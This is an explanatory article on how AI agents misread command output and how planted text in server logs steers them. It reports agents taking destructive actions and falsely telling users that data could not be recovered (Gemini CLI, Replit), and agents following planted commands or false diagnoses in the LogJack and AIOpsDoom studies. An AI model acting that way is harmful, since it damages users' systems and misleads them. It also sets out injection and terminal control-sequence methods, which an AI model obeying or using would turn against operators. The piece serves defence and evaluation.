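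The final column matters most for anyone who supplies command output. When Bendinelli and colleagues removed the description of the system, the column names and the names of the possible answers, accuracy fell by 25 to 32 percentage points. Accuracy was slightly higher without worked examples that included the right answers. An assistant needs to be told what a number measures, and software that shortens the output can easily remove that information. For example, if the software keeps only the last line of `df`, the model no longer receives the `1K-blocks` heading, which gives the unit.

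*Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) compares reading numbers directly with analysing them in code. Two open models answered multiple-choice questions about series of numbers, such as whether a trend or a repeating pattern had changed. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, then checked all the answers, including its own, for errors.

| | Numbers in the prompt | Code only | Both |
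|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 59% | 63% | 69% |
| Invented values | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong overall approach | 33% | 10% | 9% |
| Right approach, wrong method or threshold | 7% | 24% | 19% |
| Misinterpreted result | 40% | 33% | 32% |

Code helped the models choose a workable approach, but they still misinterpreted the result in about a third of their answers. In one case, an agent measured the period of a square wave by counting how often the values changed sign. The code ran correctly, but the pattern changed halfway through, and the agent mistook the rest for a constant signal. The error rates are approximate because two researchers agreed only moderately when they labelled a sample by hand.

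These results suggest that models now rarely invent values or make plain arithmetic errors, at least when they have the data and can run code. They still often misinterpret numbers or compare them incorrectly. A user checking an assistant's work should therefore spend less time redoing the arithmetic and more time checking that it used the right numbers.

### When the user and the reading disagree

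A user might tell an assistant that a server is out of memory and paste the `free -m` output above, which shows 72% available. The assistant should point out the conflict, but it may accept the user's claim instead.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with four open models of 4 to 35 billion parameters. In one task, motion sensor data showed that a person was walking, but the person claimed to be sitting. The sensor was always right, and the model had to choose among four answers.

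| Form of the evidence | Followed the sensor | Followed the user |
|---|---|---|
| Raw motion figures, such as `tBodyAcc-mean()-X: 0.2801` | 0–2% | 90–100% |
| Smart-home event log with room names | 8–38% | 63–92% |
| Health readings with a label, unit and personal baseline | 5–55% | 0–15% |

The user's influence nearly disappeared with labeled entries like "Resting HR: 95 bpm, baseline: 65 bpm". But two of the models then mostly chose an answer that neither the sensor nor the user supported, so the labels didn't make them accurate. The three rows also involve different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. When the researchers kept the task the same and put the motion figures into words, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 4.0% to 15.5%.

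They also measured why raw figures had so little effect. Adding text to a prompt shifts the model's internal state by some amount $\delta$, and only the part of that shift in certain directions can change which answer the model picks. If $\Pi$ keeps just that part, its share of the shift is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{\lVert \Pi\delta \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert}$$

This share was 0.03 to 0.08 for the motion figures and 0.07 to 0.17 for the user's claim. In a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, a random shift would score about 0.03, the same as the motion figures did. These models may have been unable to interpret the figures, in which case relying on the user's claim was their only sensible option.

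Larger models may well do better, and most command output is easier to read than motion data. A simple precaution is to put a label, a unit and a normal value next to each reading, as in "load 12.0, usual at this hour 3.0". It also helps if users describe what they observed ("the site is slow") without suggesting a cause.

### Whether a command worked

Many Unix commands, including `cp`, `mv` and `chmod`, print nothing when they succeed. An agent that mistakes the lack of output for a failure may run the command again and repeat its effects.

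Empty output can also mean the account lacks the necessary privileges. If an ordinary user runs `lsof -i :443` to see which program is using the web server's port, the command may print nothing, because it can't inspect other users' processes. An assistant could conclude that the web server is down and suggest starting another. `ss -ltn` lists listening ports without looking up which processes own them, so it would show that the port is in use.

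The exit code settles some of these cases, but its meaning depends on the command. `diff` returns 1 when two files differ, which is often what the user wanted to know. On Windows, the copying tool `robocopy` returns 1 after successfully copying files, and only codes of 8 or above indicate a failure.

Pipelines are more dangerous because they can turn a failure into a zero:

```
pg_dump shop | gzip > shop.sql.gz
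```

Piping `pg_dump` into `gzip` is meant to back up a database and compress the copy. If `pg_dump` can't log in, it prints an error and returns a failure code. `gzip` then compresses the empty input without error, producing a 20-byte file. The shell reports only `gzip`'s exit code, which is zero. A script that deletes the previous backup after each success would then leave no usable backup.

An agent can cause the same problem by adding `| tail -n 20` to a test run to save tokens, since it then receives the exit code of `tail` instead of the tests' exit code. In bash, `set -o pipefail` makes the pipeline return a failure if any part of it fails. This option can cause false alarms with `head`, which may stop reading early and make the program before it exit with an error.

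Sometimes every exit code is correct and the command still hasn't achieved its purpose:

| Command | What an exit code of zero can hide | Better check |
|---|---|---|
| `sed -i s/Porrt/Port/g sshd_config` | The file did not contain `Porrt`, so nothing changed | `grep -n Port sshd_config` |
| `rm /var/log/shop.log` | A program still has the file open, so the space is still in use | `df /var`, then `sudo lsof +L1` |
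| `kubectl apply -f shop.yaml` | The cluster accepted the description, but the program keeps crashing | `kubectl rollout status deployment/shop` |
| `systemctl start shop` | For some services, only that the process started, even if it crashed a moment later | A request to the service itself |

Each check tests whether the user got what they wanted. Someone who deletes a log to free space cares about the figure from `df`, which the exit code of `rm` doesn't show.

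### How Gemini CLI lost a user's files

In July 2025, Google's terminal agent, Gemini CLI, destroyed a user's files because it continued as if a failed step had worked. According to Slashdot, the user, Anuraag Gupta, had asked it to move his coding experiments into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project".

The agent issued a command to create the folder and carried on as if it existed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* describes this as misinterpreting a failed attempt to create a directory. The agent then moved the files one at a time to the missing folder. Gupta's own analysis, as the AI Incident Database relays it, explains what Windows did with these commands. If the destination of `move` does not exist, Windows treats it as a new name for the file. With three files, the sequence would be:

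| Command | Result |
|---|---|
| `move a.py ..\new` | `a.py` becomes a file called `new` |
| `move b.py ..\new` | `b.py` becomes `new` and overwrites the contents of `a.py` |
| `move c.py ..\new` | `c.py` becomes `new` and overwrites the contents of `b.py` |

Only the last file survived. Each command moved a file, so it could look successful even though it destroyed the result of the one before. Gupta couldn't find the folder and asked the agent to undo the changes, but it failed to recover anything.

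The reason the folder was missing is less clear. The agent suggested in its final message that the command to create it had probably "failed silently", but this was a guess after the event. Whatever the cause, listing the new folder before the first move, or just after it, would have revealed the problem before any files were lost, because the first move only renamed a file.

A safer form of the command would have helped too. A commenter on Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data* pointed out that a backslash after the folder's name makes Windows report an error if the folder doesn't exist. On Linux, `mv -n -t new a.py b.py c.py` avoids the same problem because `-t` requires `new` to be a directory and `-n` prevents overwriting.

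An agent can also be wrong when it reports that data cannot be recovered. In its final message, Gemini declared the data lost, but also said that it could not search outside the project folder. In a separate incident that month, an agent from the company Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, and told him that it could not be restored. Slashdot reports that he tried the restore function anyway and it worked. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, notes that in both incidents the agents made mistakes and then handled the recovery badly. After a loss, users should therefore stop the agent, leave the disk alone and check the backups themselves before accepting that the data is lost.

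### Remedies and their limits

Many commands can print their results in a form meant for software, such as JSON. `lsblk --json --bytes` gives disk sizes as plain byte counts with a name beside each, and `ip -j -s link` does the same for network counters. This removes most uncertainty about units and columns. But the names may be no clearer than before, and a field like `errors: 480` still doesn't show the period over which the errors were counted. JSON also usually takes more tokens than a table.

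It is often better for the software to read that output itself and send the model a few finished lines:

```
memory:  11.1 GiB of 15.5 GiB available (72%)
/var:    5.0 GiB of 50.0 GiB free (10%)
load:    12.0 on 16 cores, 0.75 per core (usual: 0.70)
eth0:    480 receive errors in 40 days, 0 in the last hour
time:    14:20 UTC, 09:20 for the user in New York
```

Each line of the summary includes the unit and something to compare the number with, so the model doesn't have to work out either one. But someone has to write and test the code for every line, and a mistake in that code would mislead the model every time. The original output should stay available for questions the summary doesn't cover.

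For other figures, the model can write a short calculation and run it, or give it to the user:

```
free | awk '/^Mem:/ {printf "%.0f%% available\n", 100 * $7 / $2}'
```

This prints "72% available". If the model wrote `$4` instead of `$7`, the command would use the `free` column and print "2% available". The arithmetic would still be correct, and no error would appear. Rechtorík and colleagues found this kind of mistake in many answers even when the code worked, so whoever checks the answer needs to see the formula as well as the result.

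The assistant should also quote the line it relied on. Software can then search the original output for the quoted text, which catches copying errors and invented values with very little computation. A person can also check the conclusion against the line. If an assistant writes "memory is 98% used" above a line that includes `available 11400`, a careful reader may notice the mistake, but a user who doesn't know what `available` means will probably accept the claim.

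A second check is most useful when it relies on different evidence. Asking another model to read the same `free` output may repeat the mistake, particularly if both tend to misread that column. Two other sources can help show whether a server is really short of memory. `vmstat 1 5` shows whether the server is moving data between memory and disk, and the kernel log shows whether Linux has recently killed a program to free memory. If neither shows a problem, "98% used" is very likely a misreading.

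A labelled number and a quoted line of output are enough to answer a question about free memory. Before running a command that deletes or overwrites something, however, the agent should confirm the result of the previous step with a separate command, and stop if the two disagree. If the previous step was a backup, the agent should restore it to a test database and count the rows, because a backup may be impossible to restore even if the command produced a large file and returned an exit code of zero.

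## How untrusted text in output steers an assistant

A model can give harmful advice even when it reads a log correctly, because a stranger may have written part of the log. The logs of almost any public server contain untrusted text, meaning text that someone other than the user or the operator could have written.

### From a failed web request to the model

Suppose a visitor to an online shop requests a page that does not exist.

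1. The visitor's browser sends the shop's server the address of the page, the address of the page that linked to it, and the browser's own name. A visitor with simple tools can replace any of these with other text.
2. The server can't find the page. It writes an error to its log and includes what the visitor sent, so that staff can trace the fault.
3. An administrator asks an assistant why the shop is returning errors, or an alert starts an agent automatically.
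4. The software reads the latest lines of the log and adds them to the context.

The log entry might look like this, with square brackets in place of the visitor's text:

```
2026-12-04T14:31:07Z ERROR page not found: "[address]"
    referrer: "[previous page]"  browser: "[name]"  client: 203.0.113.9
```

The server supplied the time and the words "page not found", but the visitor controls all three quoted fields and needs no account or password to do so. As Shah points out, any user whose input causes an application error can usually get text into a log. A person can tell from the quotation marks where the visitor's text begins and ends, but nothing forces a model to treat them as boundaries.

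Logging the input is reasonable because staff need the address to find the broken link. The logged text was mostly harmless when only people and search tools read it.

### Other ways in

| Text | Who can write it | Where an assistant may read it |
|---|---|---|
| User name in a failed login | Anyone who can reach the login service | `journalctl -u sshd` |
| File name | Anyone who can upload a file or supply an archive | `ls`, `find` |
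| Commit message or branch name | Any contributor to the project | `git log` |
| Build or test output | Authors of the code and of everything it depends on | Build log |
| Message during installation | The package's maintainer | `npm install` |
| Greeting banner | Whoever runs the other machine | `ssh` |
| Process name and arguments | Any account on the machine | `ps aux` |

The risk depends on how many people can write the text. Anyone on the internet can add a line to a public web server's log, while only colleagues can write commit messages in a company's private project. Commands like `free` and `uptime` print almost no text that a stranger could write, although a stranger can still raise the load `uptime` reports by sending more requests.

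The assistant's own software can also carry an attack. Shah cites an incident in which an attacker added a prompt to the code editor extension for Amazon's Q Developer, a programming assistant. The prompt contained instructions for the AI to delete cloud storage, servers and user accounts.

Agents can also pass planted text to each other. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's testers, working in simulated environments, found text that made an agent copy it into email replies, files and Slack messages. Similarly, on an operations team, one agent could read a log and write an incident summary that a second agent then reads. If the first agent read untrusted text, its summary is untrusted too.

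### Orders and false explanations

Some planted text is written to look like an instruction from the user or the operator, and it works if the model mistakes data for a command. Other text gives a false explanation of the fault, along with a harmful repair. A model can accept that explanation without mistaking the log for an instruction, because the user asked for a cause and a fix and the log appears to contain both.

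Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, call these two problems "attribution confusion" and "judgment manipulation". They also define what it would mean to be safe from the latter. Let $q$ be the user's question, $d$ the data that the agent has to read and $J(q, d)$ the agent's conclusion. Let $\delta$ be added text that does not change the correct answer. A safe agent would then satisfy

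$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d)$$

where $d \oplus \delta$ is the data with the text inserted. In the shop example, $d$ is the log and $\delta$ might be a visitor's claim that an outdated program caused the errors. The claim doesn't make the program outdated, so the agent should reach the same conclusion with or without it.

This condition is hard to check on a real server because checking it requires knowing the correct answer, which is what the user wanted from the assistant. The model also can't ignore all advice in command output. If an installation on Debian is interrupted, the package manager `apt` stops with an error at the next install and prints the command that repairs the problem. Running that command is usually right. But the model may not be able to tell from the text whether advice was written by `apt` or by a stranger.

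An attack can also aim to leak data. In an example from Qu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate. Text in a log leads the agent to put environment variables in the email, including any passwords they contain. The agent takes only the actions the user requested, and only the contents of the email are wrong.

In 2025, according to Cross, hidden text in an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out confidential data without the user clicking on anything. So an assistant that can send messages can do harm even if it can't change a server.

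### Planted commands in cloud logs

LogJack, Shah's benchmark of planted commands in Amazon cloud logs, has 42 entries, of which 32 contain an attack and 10 are harmless. The entries include application logs, error reports, build output and records of account activity. Some of the attacks are obvious, while others resemble a company's own repair procedures. The planted commands would, for example, give an account more privileges, send data to an outsider, or download and run code.

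Shah tested the eight models in April 2026. Each could read logs and request commands, but the test software intercepted the commands, so none of them ran. It also ended each trial at the first dangerous command. Every model read every entry five times under each of three instructions:

- **Fixing allowed:** the agent could investigate and fix problems.
- **Report only:** the agent should report its findings and not carry out any fixes.
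- **Fixing required:** the agent should carry out any fix it identified.

In this table, a "copied" command matched the planted one exactly. "Any dangerous command" also includes altered copies and commands the model wrote itself.

| Model | Copied command, fixing allowed | Any dangerous command, fixing allowed | Attack spotted, fixing allowed | Copied command, report only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
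| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6.3% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 71.9% | 0% |

The column of copied commands understates the problem because it leaves out planted commands that a model repeated with one detail changed. Devstral copied a command in 15.6% of trials but requested something dangerous in 57.5%. Its stated justification for one request to extend an account's privileges was that the logs documented the solution.

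The "report only" instruction reduced the rate at which GPT-4o requested the planted command from 52.5% to zero, but Llama still requested it in 30% of trials. The test counted only the commands that models requested, so a model that requested nothing may still have recommended the planted command in its report. Such a recommendation is the main danger when an assistant only suggests commands.

For the "fixing required" instruction, Shah gives attack results only for the six entries that would run an attacker's code. GPT-4o requested that code in 28 of 30 trials, up from 22 when fixing was allowed but not required. Llama's count fell from 29 to 19. The two Claude models never requested it under any instruction.

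Sonnet's rate of zero is encouraging but less certain than it looks. Shah treats all 160 trials as independent and calculates that the true rate could be as high as 2.3%. But the five trials of each entry tend to give the same result. For example, one attack on GPT-4o failed all five times and another succeeded all five times. If the five trials always agreed, there would be only 32 independent results, and the true rate could be as high as 11%.

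Commercial filters hardly helped: Microsoft's flagged 1 of the 32 attack entries, Google's flagged none, and Amazon's did not inspect tool output.

### Spotting an attack and still doing damage

Sonnet spotted the attack in 115 trials and requested a dangerous command in 31. None of these commands exactly copied the planted one. According to Shah, the model wrote them itself while trying to investigate and repair the fault. After a model rejects a planted command, it still has the user's request to answer, and the attacker's account of the fault is still in its context. It may therefore try to repair a problem the attacker invented.

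Shah concludes that spotting attacks and resisting them are separate abilities. The totals don't prove this, because 115 and 31 add up to less than 160, so Sonnet may never have done both in the same trial. One case with Gemini 2.5 Pro is better evidence. The model recognised a planted command as suspicious and removed the web address that would have received stolen data, but still requested the rest of the command, which changed a setting on a production system.

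An assistant's warning about a suspicious log entry therefore does not guarantee that the rest of its answer is safe. If a warning appears, the user should remove the entry and ask again in a new conversation.

Some models also requested dangerous commands after reading the harmless entries. When models were allowed to fix problems, Llama requested them in 44% of trials, Opus 4.6 in 18%, Sonnet in none, and the others in at most 4%. Some of these entries described incidents that staff had already resolved and included the commands they had used. Shah suggests that models differ in whether they treat such text as information or as instructions. A model that treats it as instructions may repeat an old repair, which could restore a permission that someone has since removed for good reason.

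For Opus, this rate is slightly higher than the 15.6% on the attack entries, so much of its risky behaviour may have come from a strong tendency to attempt fixes rather than from the attacks. The planted text seems to have contributed to Sonnet's risky behaviour, since its rate on harmless logs was zero. The comparison is rough because the two sets of entries describe different faults. Shah also used text patterns to identify dangerous commands and did not test how accurate those patterns were.

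When given the harmless logs and told only to report, no model requested a dangerous command. That instruction is worth including for any agent that only has to diagnose a problem, even if an attack is unlikely.

### False diagnoses

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) tests attacks that work mainly through false explanations. (AIOps is the use of AI to run IT operations.) Its attack program, AIOpsDoom, starts with no knowledge of how an application works internally. It finds the application's public pages and sends requests that are likely to fail, planting text in fields that the application might record. On a test version of a social network, 120 requests left planted text in 29 records.

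In the main experiment, the failed requests could also launch the agent, because more than 100 errors in a minute set off an alert that started it investigating. The attacker could therefore choose both what the agent read and when it started reading.

The planted text gave a plausible cause for the errors and one of three harmful repairs: adding an untrusted source of software, going back to a version with a known security hole, or weakening a security setting. The researchers combined each repair with three applications, two agent designs and two models, and ran each of the 36 combinations five times. In 90% of the 180 trials, the agent proposed the attacker's repair. Another model judged whether each proposal matched the attacker's, and a manual check of 20 trials found no errors in its judgements.

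For comparison, the researchers replaced the false diagnoses with ten standard injections, which openly try to override the agent's task. They ran each injection three times on the combination of application, agent and model that had been easiest to attack, and none succeeded. In 53.6% of these trials, the agent recognised the text as malicious, and in 42.9% it ignored the text and diagnosed something else.

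This is good evidence that resistance to planted instructions doesn't carry over to planted explanations. A security test that contains only explicit instructions could therefore make an agent look much safer than it is.

The attack's success also depended on how much visitor text the application recorded. It succeeded in 97% of trials on the social network but in 82% on a hotel booking system, which recorded only the URLs of visitors' requests. URL encoding garbled much of the planted text.

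Agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one trial, the planted text blamed the web server, and the agent looked up the server's exact version and added it to the explanation. An administrator who checked the version would find it was correct. This weakens human approval as a safeguard, though the study measured only what agents proposed and did not test how often people would accept it.

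The 90% figure probably doesn't apply to current agents. It comes from tests of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are old models, and the attack succeeded less often with the newer GPT-4.1 (84% of trials) than with GPT-4o (96%). The applications also had no real fault, so there was little evidence for any explanation besides the planted one. The correct diagnosis was that someone was sending junk requests. During a real outage, genuine errors might help the agent find the actual cause.

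### How often attacks work on current models

The newest independent figures come from PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a November 2026 benchmark. It hides attacks in the material for long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and checks whether the agent does something harmful, such as leaking data.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
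| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% ± 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% ± 7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% ± 4.0 |

The best models are much harder to steer than those in LogJack, but none is immune. Newer versions aren't always safer, since attacks succeeded more often on Kimi K3.1 Pro than on Kimi K3. Anyone who chooses a downloadable model to keep command output away from outside providers should check how well it resists attacks, because it may be easier to steer.

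PromptArmor is a security company and has a commercial interest in showing that attacks work. It also built the benchmark around methods that succeed against the latest models. The tasks are very different from reading server logs, so the ranking of the models is more useful than the exact rates.

The laboratories' own tests found lower success rates. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, in results from August 2026, attacks hidden in emails, files, code and tool responses succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks typed directly by the user succeeded in about 0.05%. Later figures, which Cross takes from another site's analysis of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), imply that hidden attacks succeeded in 2.87% of attempts against GPT-6 Sol and 4.20% against the smaller Luna.

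GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both sets of tests, and PromptArmor's rate is almost nine times OpenAI's. Differences in the tasks and attacks could account for the whole gap, but training may also contribute. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks generated by an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and the model became highly resistant to that attacker. A model may do less well against attacks unlike those it trained on.

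Anthropic's results show how much the setting matters. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When it operated a graphical desktop without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, compared with 57.1% with safeguards. Programming tasks are the closest of these tests to terminal work. Digital Applied (2026) reports that on such tasks, attackers who adapted their methods to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Both rates are higher than the 0% for Opus 4.6, though the tests may have differed.

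Even a low rate matters when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

At the 2.87% attack success rate for GPT-6 Sol, a stranger would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. The formula overstates the risk, because an attack that has failed once is more likely to fail again. For Opus 4.6 on the desktop, it predicts an 86% chance of success within ten attempts, which is higher than the rate measured after 200. Still, a visitor can send a web server thousands of requests at almost no cost, so even with the best current models, operators should limit what an agent can do if an attack succeeds.

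### When the screen and the model's text differ

An administrator who looks through a log before giving it to an assistant can miss planted text because of terminal control sequences. These are short strings of characters that a terminal treats as commands instead of displaying. They change colours, move the cursor or clear the screen, and ordinary programs use them for progress bars and red error messages.

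If a stranger's text contains control sequences and the logging program doesn't remove them, they end up in the log. When the administrator prints the log, the terminal executes them and may hide or overwrite part of the text. A model that receives the same log through a pipe still gets all the characters, including those the administrator never saw.

A capture of the screen is closer to what the user sees, because it leaves out text that the terminal has overwritten. It can still contain text in the same colour as the background, which a person can't see but the model can read.

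The assistant's answer can cause trouble too. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa*, a post on a security blog, shows that models can both read and write control sequences. In its demonstrations, a user asked a small command-line program to summarise a file or web page from an attacker. Planted text made the model include control sequences in its summary, and the terminal obeyed them. Depending on the terminal, they could:

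- clear the screen or hide part of the answer
- display a link containing data from the conversation
- put text on the user's clipboard, which some terminals would run as a command as soon as the user pasted it

These demonstrations used a version of GPT-4o, and newer models may be harder to steer. But the weakness is in the program that prints the answer, so a better model doesn't remove it.

The fix is to print control characters visibly, so that the terminal has nothing to obey. On Linux and macOS, `cat -v error.log` does this for a file. The escape character, which begins most control sequences, appears as `^[`. A harmless error message with its first word in red would look like this:

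```
^[[31mERROR^[[0m page not found
```

`cat -v` also garbles non-ASCII letters, turning `é` into `M-CM-)`. Software that prepares output for a model should therefore convert only the control characters. It should show the user the converted text before sending it, so that the user and the model read the same thing. It should also convert any control characters in the model's answer before printing it.

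## Limiting what untrusted text can cause

Making control characters visible helps an administrator notice planted text, but the model still reads it. Operators can remove such text before the model reads it, try to make the model ignore it, restrict the commands that can follow, or prepare to reverse the damage. Each defence misses something, so most systems need several.

### Replacing visitors' text with labels

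Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, against the false diagnoses they had planted in logs. It relies on the fact that the application's own code writes most of each log entry, and a visitor's text fills only certain fields. Software can therefore find those fields in advance:

1. A program lists the application's public pages and forms, then sends requests with a harmless marker string in every input it can change.
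2. The software collects all the logs, metrics and traces, and searches them for the marker.
3. For each kind of entry that contains the marker, a language model writes a template that matches the entry and names its parts. The part that held the marker counts as untrusted.
4. Once the agent is in use, the software compares each entry with the templates before the agent reads it, and replaces the untrusted parts with labels.

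A failed login at the online shop would go through these stages:

```
Marker:    ERROR login failed: user "MARKER7Q" not registered, client: 203.0.113.9
Template:  ERROR login failed: user "<user, untrusted>" not registered, client: <address>
Real entry: ERROR login failed: user "[visitor's text]" not registered, client: 203.0.113.9
For agent: ERROR login failed: user "User#12" not registered, client: 203.0.113.9
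```

If the visitor typed a false explanation as a user name, the agent reads only `User#12`. As in redaction, repeated text keeps the same label, so 400 failed logins with one user name still stand out. Staff can read the original log. DualView, one of the systems surveyed in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026), treats web pages similarly, giving the model symbols and people the original text.

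A visitor's text can contain anything, including a quotation mark that makes the field seem to end early. AIOpsShield therefore swaps the marker for five random strings of printable characters and asks the model for one template that fits them all. It tests the template and sends any errors back to the model. Pasquini and colleagues still recommend that a person check the result.

The set-up produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel booking system and 132 for the third application, an online shop. When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. However, the attack and the defence use the same program to find fields that a visitor can fill, which weakens the test. An attacker with a different program might find a field that the set-up missed.

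The researchers also measured whether the labels made the agent worse at its job. They gave it 12 tasks with a real fault and no attack, three times each. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. But the tasks covered only two kinds of fault, an unregistered database user and a wrong port, and visitors' text probably wouldn't help with either. The agent also failed every run of the three tasks that asked for an analysis of the cause, with and without AIOpsShield. The results therefore give some evidence about detecting, locating and repairing these faults, but they can't show whether the labels make causes harder to find.

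### Where the labels fall short

Koetzle and Pasquini's *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?* gives three reasons why the defence works, though each can fail to hold. An application produces a limited set of telemetry that its developers defined in advance, the telemetry has a predictable structure, and diagnosis doesn't need the visitors' text.

The set-up may not trigger every message, because it runs before the agent goes into service, probably while the application is healthy, and some messages appear only during an outage. For example, a shop might log a customer's delivery note only when the courier's system is down. A new release can also add messages, so operators should repeat the set-up after each release. If an entry matches no template, AIOpsShield passes it on unchanged. An operator could withhold such entries instead, but an unfamiliar error is often the most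 useful line in the log.

Some output has no structure that a template can capture, such as a crash report that mixes a visitor's text with program data. AIOpsShield also covers only telemetry, so it doesn't remove planted text from file names, commit messages or a malicious tool.

Sometimes the visitor's text is itself the cause of the fault. Suppose the shop puts customers' names into a database query without handling apostrophes. A customer called O'Brien can't register, and the agent reads this:

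```
ERROR registration failed: database syntax error, customer "Customer#31"
```

Because the apostrophe that would explain the error is missing, the agent sees no difference between the registrations that fail and those that succeed, and may blame the database. It could then miss the real cause, which is also a security hole that an attacker could use to run database commands.

The software could add a description computed from the field, as in `Customer#31 (7 characters, 1 apostrophe)`. A visitor can affect the numbers but can't write a sentence in the description. However, someone has to predict which properties will matter. When the description leaves out something the agent needs, the agent should be able to ask a person to look at the original field.

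Filters that search for attacks leave the log intact, but they don't work well here. Of three that Pasquini and colleagues tested, two missed every false diagnosis and the third missed 85%.

### Marking output as data

If the software can't remove a stranger's text, it can surround that text with markers indicating that the model should treat it as data. This adds almost no overhead and keeps all the information. But the markers are just more text for the model to interpret, and an attacker who knows the closing marker can include it in the planted text to make the rest seem to come from someone else. Using a new random marker for each output prevents that trick.

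The model may also treat the marker as a sign that the text is trustworthy. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, report that this happened when they attacked a security-testing agent whose software marked web pages like this. They inferred it from successful attacks, which is weaker evidence than comparing results with and without the marker.

*Standing, Not Truth* (2026) found a related problem in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The researchers turned publishers' descriptions of their own products into quotations with the publisher's name in front. The model repeated the attribution but still reasoned as if the claim were true. Given a server log, a model might similarly write "according to text in a visitor's request, the web server is outdated" and then recommend the repair the visitor suggested.

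*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) could detect source markers in models' internal states, but the models were still unreliable at handling untrusted text that claimed authority. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves a more general limit. If a marking method always gives different texts different marked versions, some possible model reacts to the marked text exactly as it would to the original. Marking therefore protects an agent only if its model responds to the marks as intended, and the proof's description of the agent gives no way to check that.

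### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to prioritize some sources over others. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order of priority for its models: system, developer, user, tool. Command output falls under tool, the lowest priority, so an instruction in a log should never override the user's request.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Mini on simple conflicts between instructions. In one kind of exercise, the model gets a higher-ranking instruction to answer only "yes" or "no" and a lower-ranking message meant to make it do something else. A short program checks the answer, so grading doesn't depend on another model's judgement. After training, the model's score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 on a test of conflicts between system and user instructions, but stayed at 0.86 for conflicts between system and developer instructions.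 The model also became more resistant to attacks in tool output, but its score for how much people preferred its answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) ranks sources of instructions in five levels. During training, the model has to prefer the right answer by a wider margin when the conflicting sources are further apart in rank.

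Ranking should help against text disguised as an instruction, but probably less against a false diagnosis, which may not conflict with the user's request.

An agent also can't simply ignore every instruction it finds, as the repair advice from `apt` shows. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, tested this with terminal tasks that left out a necessary detail. A file or command output that the agent was likely to read contained the missing detail along with an unrelated, harmless instruction, such as one to create an extra file. The researchers measured how often agents completed the task after seeing the detail ($U$) and how often they ignored the unrelated instruction ($R$), then multiplied the two:

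$$T = U \cdot R$$

| Model | Used the needed detail ($U$) | Ignored the unrelated instruction ($R$) | Combined score ($T$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 72% | 52% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% | 12% | 9% |

GPT-5.5 was the best at using the needed detail but usually carried out the unrelated instruction as well. Newer models have replaced most of the models tested, so the ranking may have changed. The more lasting result is that, among the six defences against prompt injection that Mavali and colleagues tried, those that stopped agents from following the unrelated instruction often also stopped them from using the detail they needed. Anyone who adds such a defence should check that the agent can still solve ordinary problems.

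### Read-only tools and separate accounts

Restrictions outside the model still work when planted text has fooled it. The MCP server that goose used in the disk example, for instance, offers the model a fixed set of read-only tools by default, such as tools to list services or measure disk use. Red Hat vets the commands behind these tools in advance, and the model can't open a shell.

One tool reads only the log files on a list that the administrator writes. According to RHEL Lightspeed's *Security Best Practices*, the tool can't read any file until that list exists. The example list includes `/var/log/secure`, where RHEL records failed logins, including user names that strangers have typed. A short list reduces how much text the agent can read, but the listed files may still contain an attack.

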